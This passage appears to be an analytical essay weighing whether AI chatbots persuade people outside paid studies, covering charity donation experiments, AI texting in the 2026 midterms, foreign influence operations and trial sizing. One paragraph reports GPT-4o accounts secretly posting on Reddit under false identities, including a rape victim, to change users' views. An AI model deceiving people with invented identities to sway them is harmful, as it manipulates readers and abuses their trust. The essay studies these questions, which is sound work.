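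Chen, Kalla and colleagues acknowledge the difference in treatment, and that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. There is a case for discounting chatbots less than adverts, since anyone who answers a chatbot must be paying some attention. Newer models are also more persuasive than the ones in this study. But nobody has measured the right discount, so the claim that chatbots are cheaper than adverts is little more than a guess.

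In the £1 experiment, Claude raised an extra 21p per person. A charity that paid $3.68 to start each conversation would lose money unless people gave far more than they could in that experiment. A chatbot makes more sense for visitors who are already on the charity's website, because the charity doesn't have to pay for more advertising to reach them.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections experimented with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites figures from this coverage for one campaign, in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

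Out of every 1,000 voters, 17 replied and two or three stayed for at least an hour. Those two or three may have spent longer with the chatbot than almost anyone in the experiments, where conversations usually lasted 7 to 14 minutes. They were probably the most interested voters, and many may already have agreed with the campaign. That limits how many minds the chatbot could change, but they might be good people to ask for a donation or a signature.

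Unwanted messages may also reduce goodwill toward a campaign or charity. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures changes in attitude when people have no choice about seeing the message, but not whether they consider it legitimate. They ran an experiment in the US and the UK on how people judge such outreach. This matters especially to charities, because a supporter who resents a chatbot can cancel a monthly donation worth much more than the chatbot would have raised. The paid donation experiments can't measure this loss, since their participants had no existing relationship with the charity.

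### Scarce attention or early days?

Simon argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that models' persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world, because study participants have agreed in advance to listen.

Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and admitted they weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that the Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI messages had been winning voters over late in the race.

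This is weak evidence about conversation, because adverts made with AI don't test whether a model can persuade people by talking with them, as the experiments did. Polls are also far too imprecise to detect the effect of the chatbots that campaigns did use. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot wins over a tenth of those. The campaign gains 0.17 percentage points, which is much smaller than a four-point polling error.

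Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations by foreign governments. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Fluent text evidently didn't attract an audience, which supports the view that attention is scarce. But the report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI can only describe the operations it catches.

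Linch gives the best example of persuasion outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing views. When OpenAI asked contractors to rate written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim.

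Linch thinks this suggests that laboratory tests can understate what models can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from using the methods a real manipulator would use. That is a fair point, but ratings by contractors and changed minds on Reddit are different measures, so the 20-point gap doesn't show how much the lies helped. The forum's users have also asked strangers to argue with them, so a model there doesn't have to win their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that current models are between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes holding attention and building relationships.

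For now, scarce attention explains the evidence better. In Kalla's experiment, one open conversation had a large effect on people who had been using a chatbot for weeks, so they were still easy to persuade. The adverts and campaign texts failed earlier, because almost nobody replied. But these are only a few cases from the technology's first years, and people's willingness to talk to chatbots may change quickly.

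These explanations lead to different predictions. If attention is the main limit, more persuasive models should make little difference to campaigns, and reply rates should stay at 1 or 2%. Most of the influence would then come from chatbots people already use for advice, shopping or company. If it is too early to see large effects, reply rates should rise and conversations should get longer as people get used to talking with machines, and later elections should show larger effects than the 2026 midterms did. If the influence is already there but hard to see, large randomised trials should find effects that polls and news reports have missed.

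Such trials would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of visitors to a charity's website donate, and the charity offers a random half of them a chatbot. If 2% of those offered the chatbot use it, and their chance of donating rises by 10 percentage points, the share of that half who donate rises from 5% to 5.2%. By the usual formula, the charity would need about 190,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large charity could manage this, and it would learn how much money the chatbot raised from people who weren't paid to talk to it.
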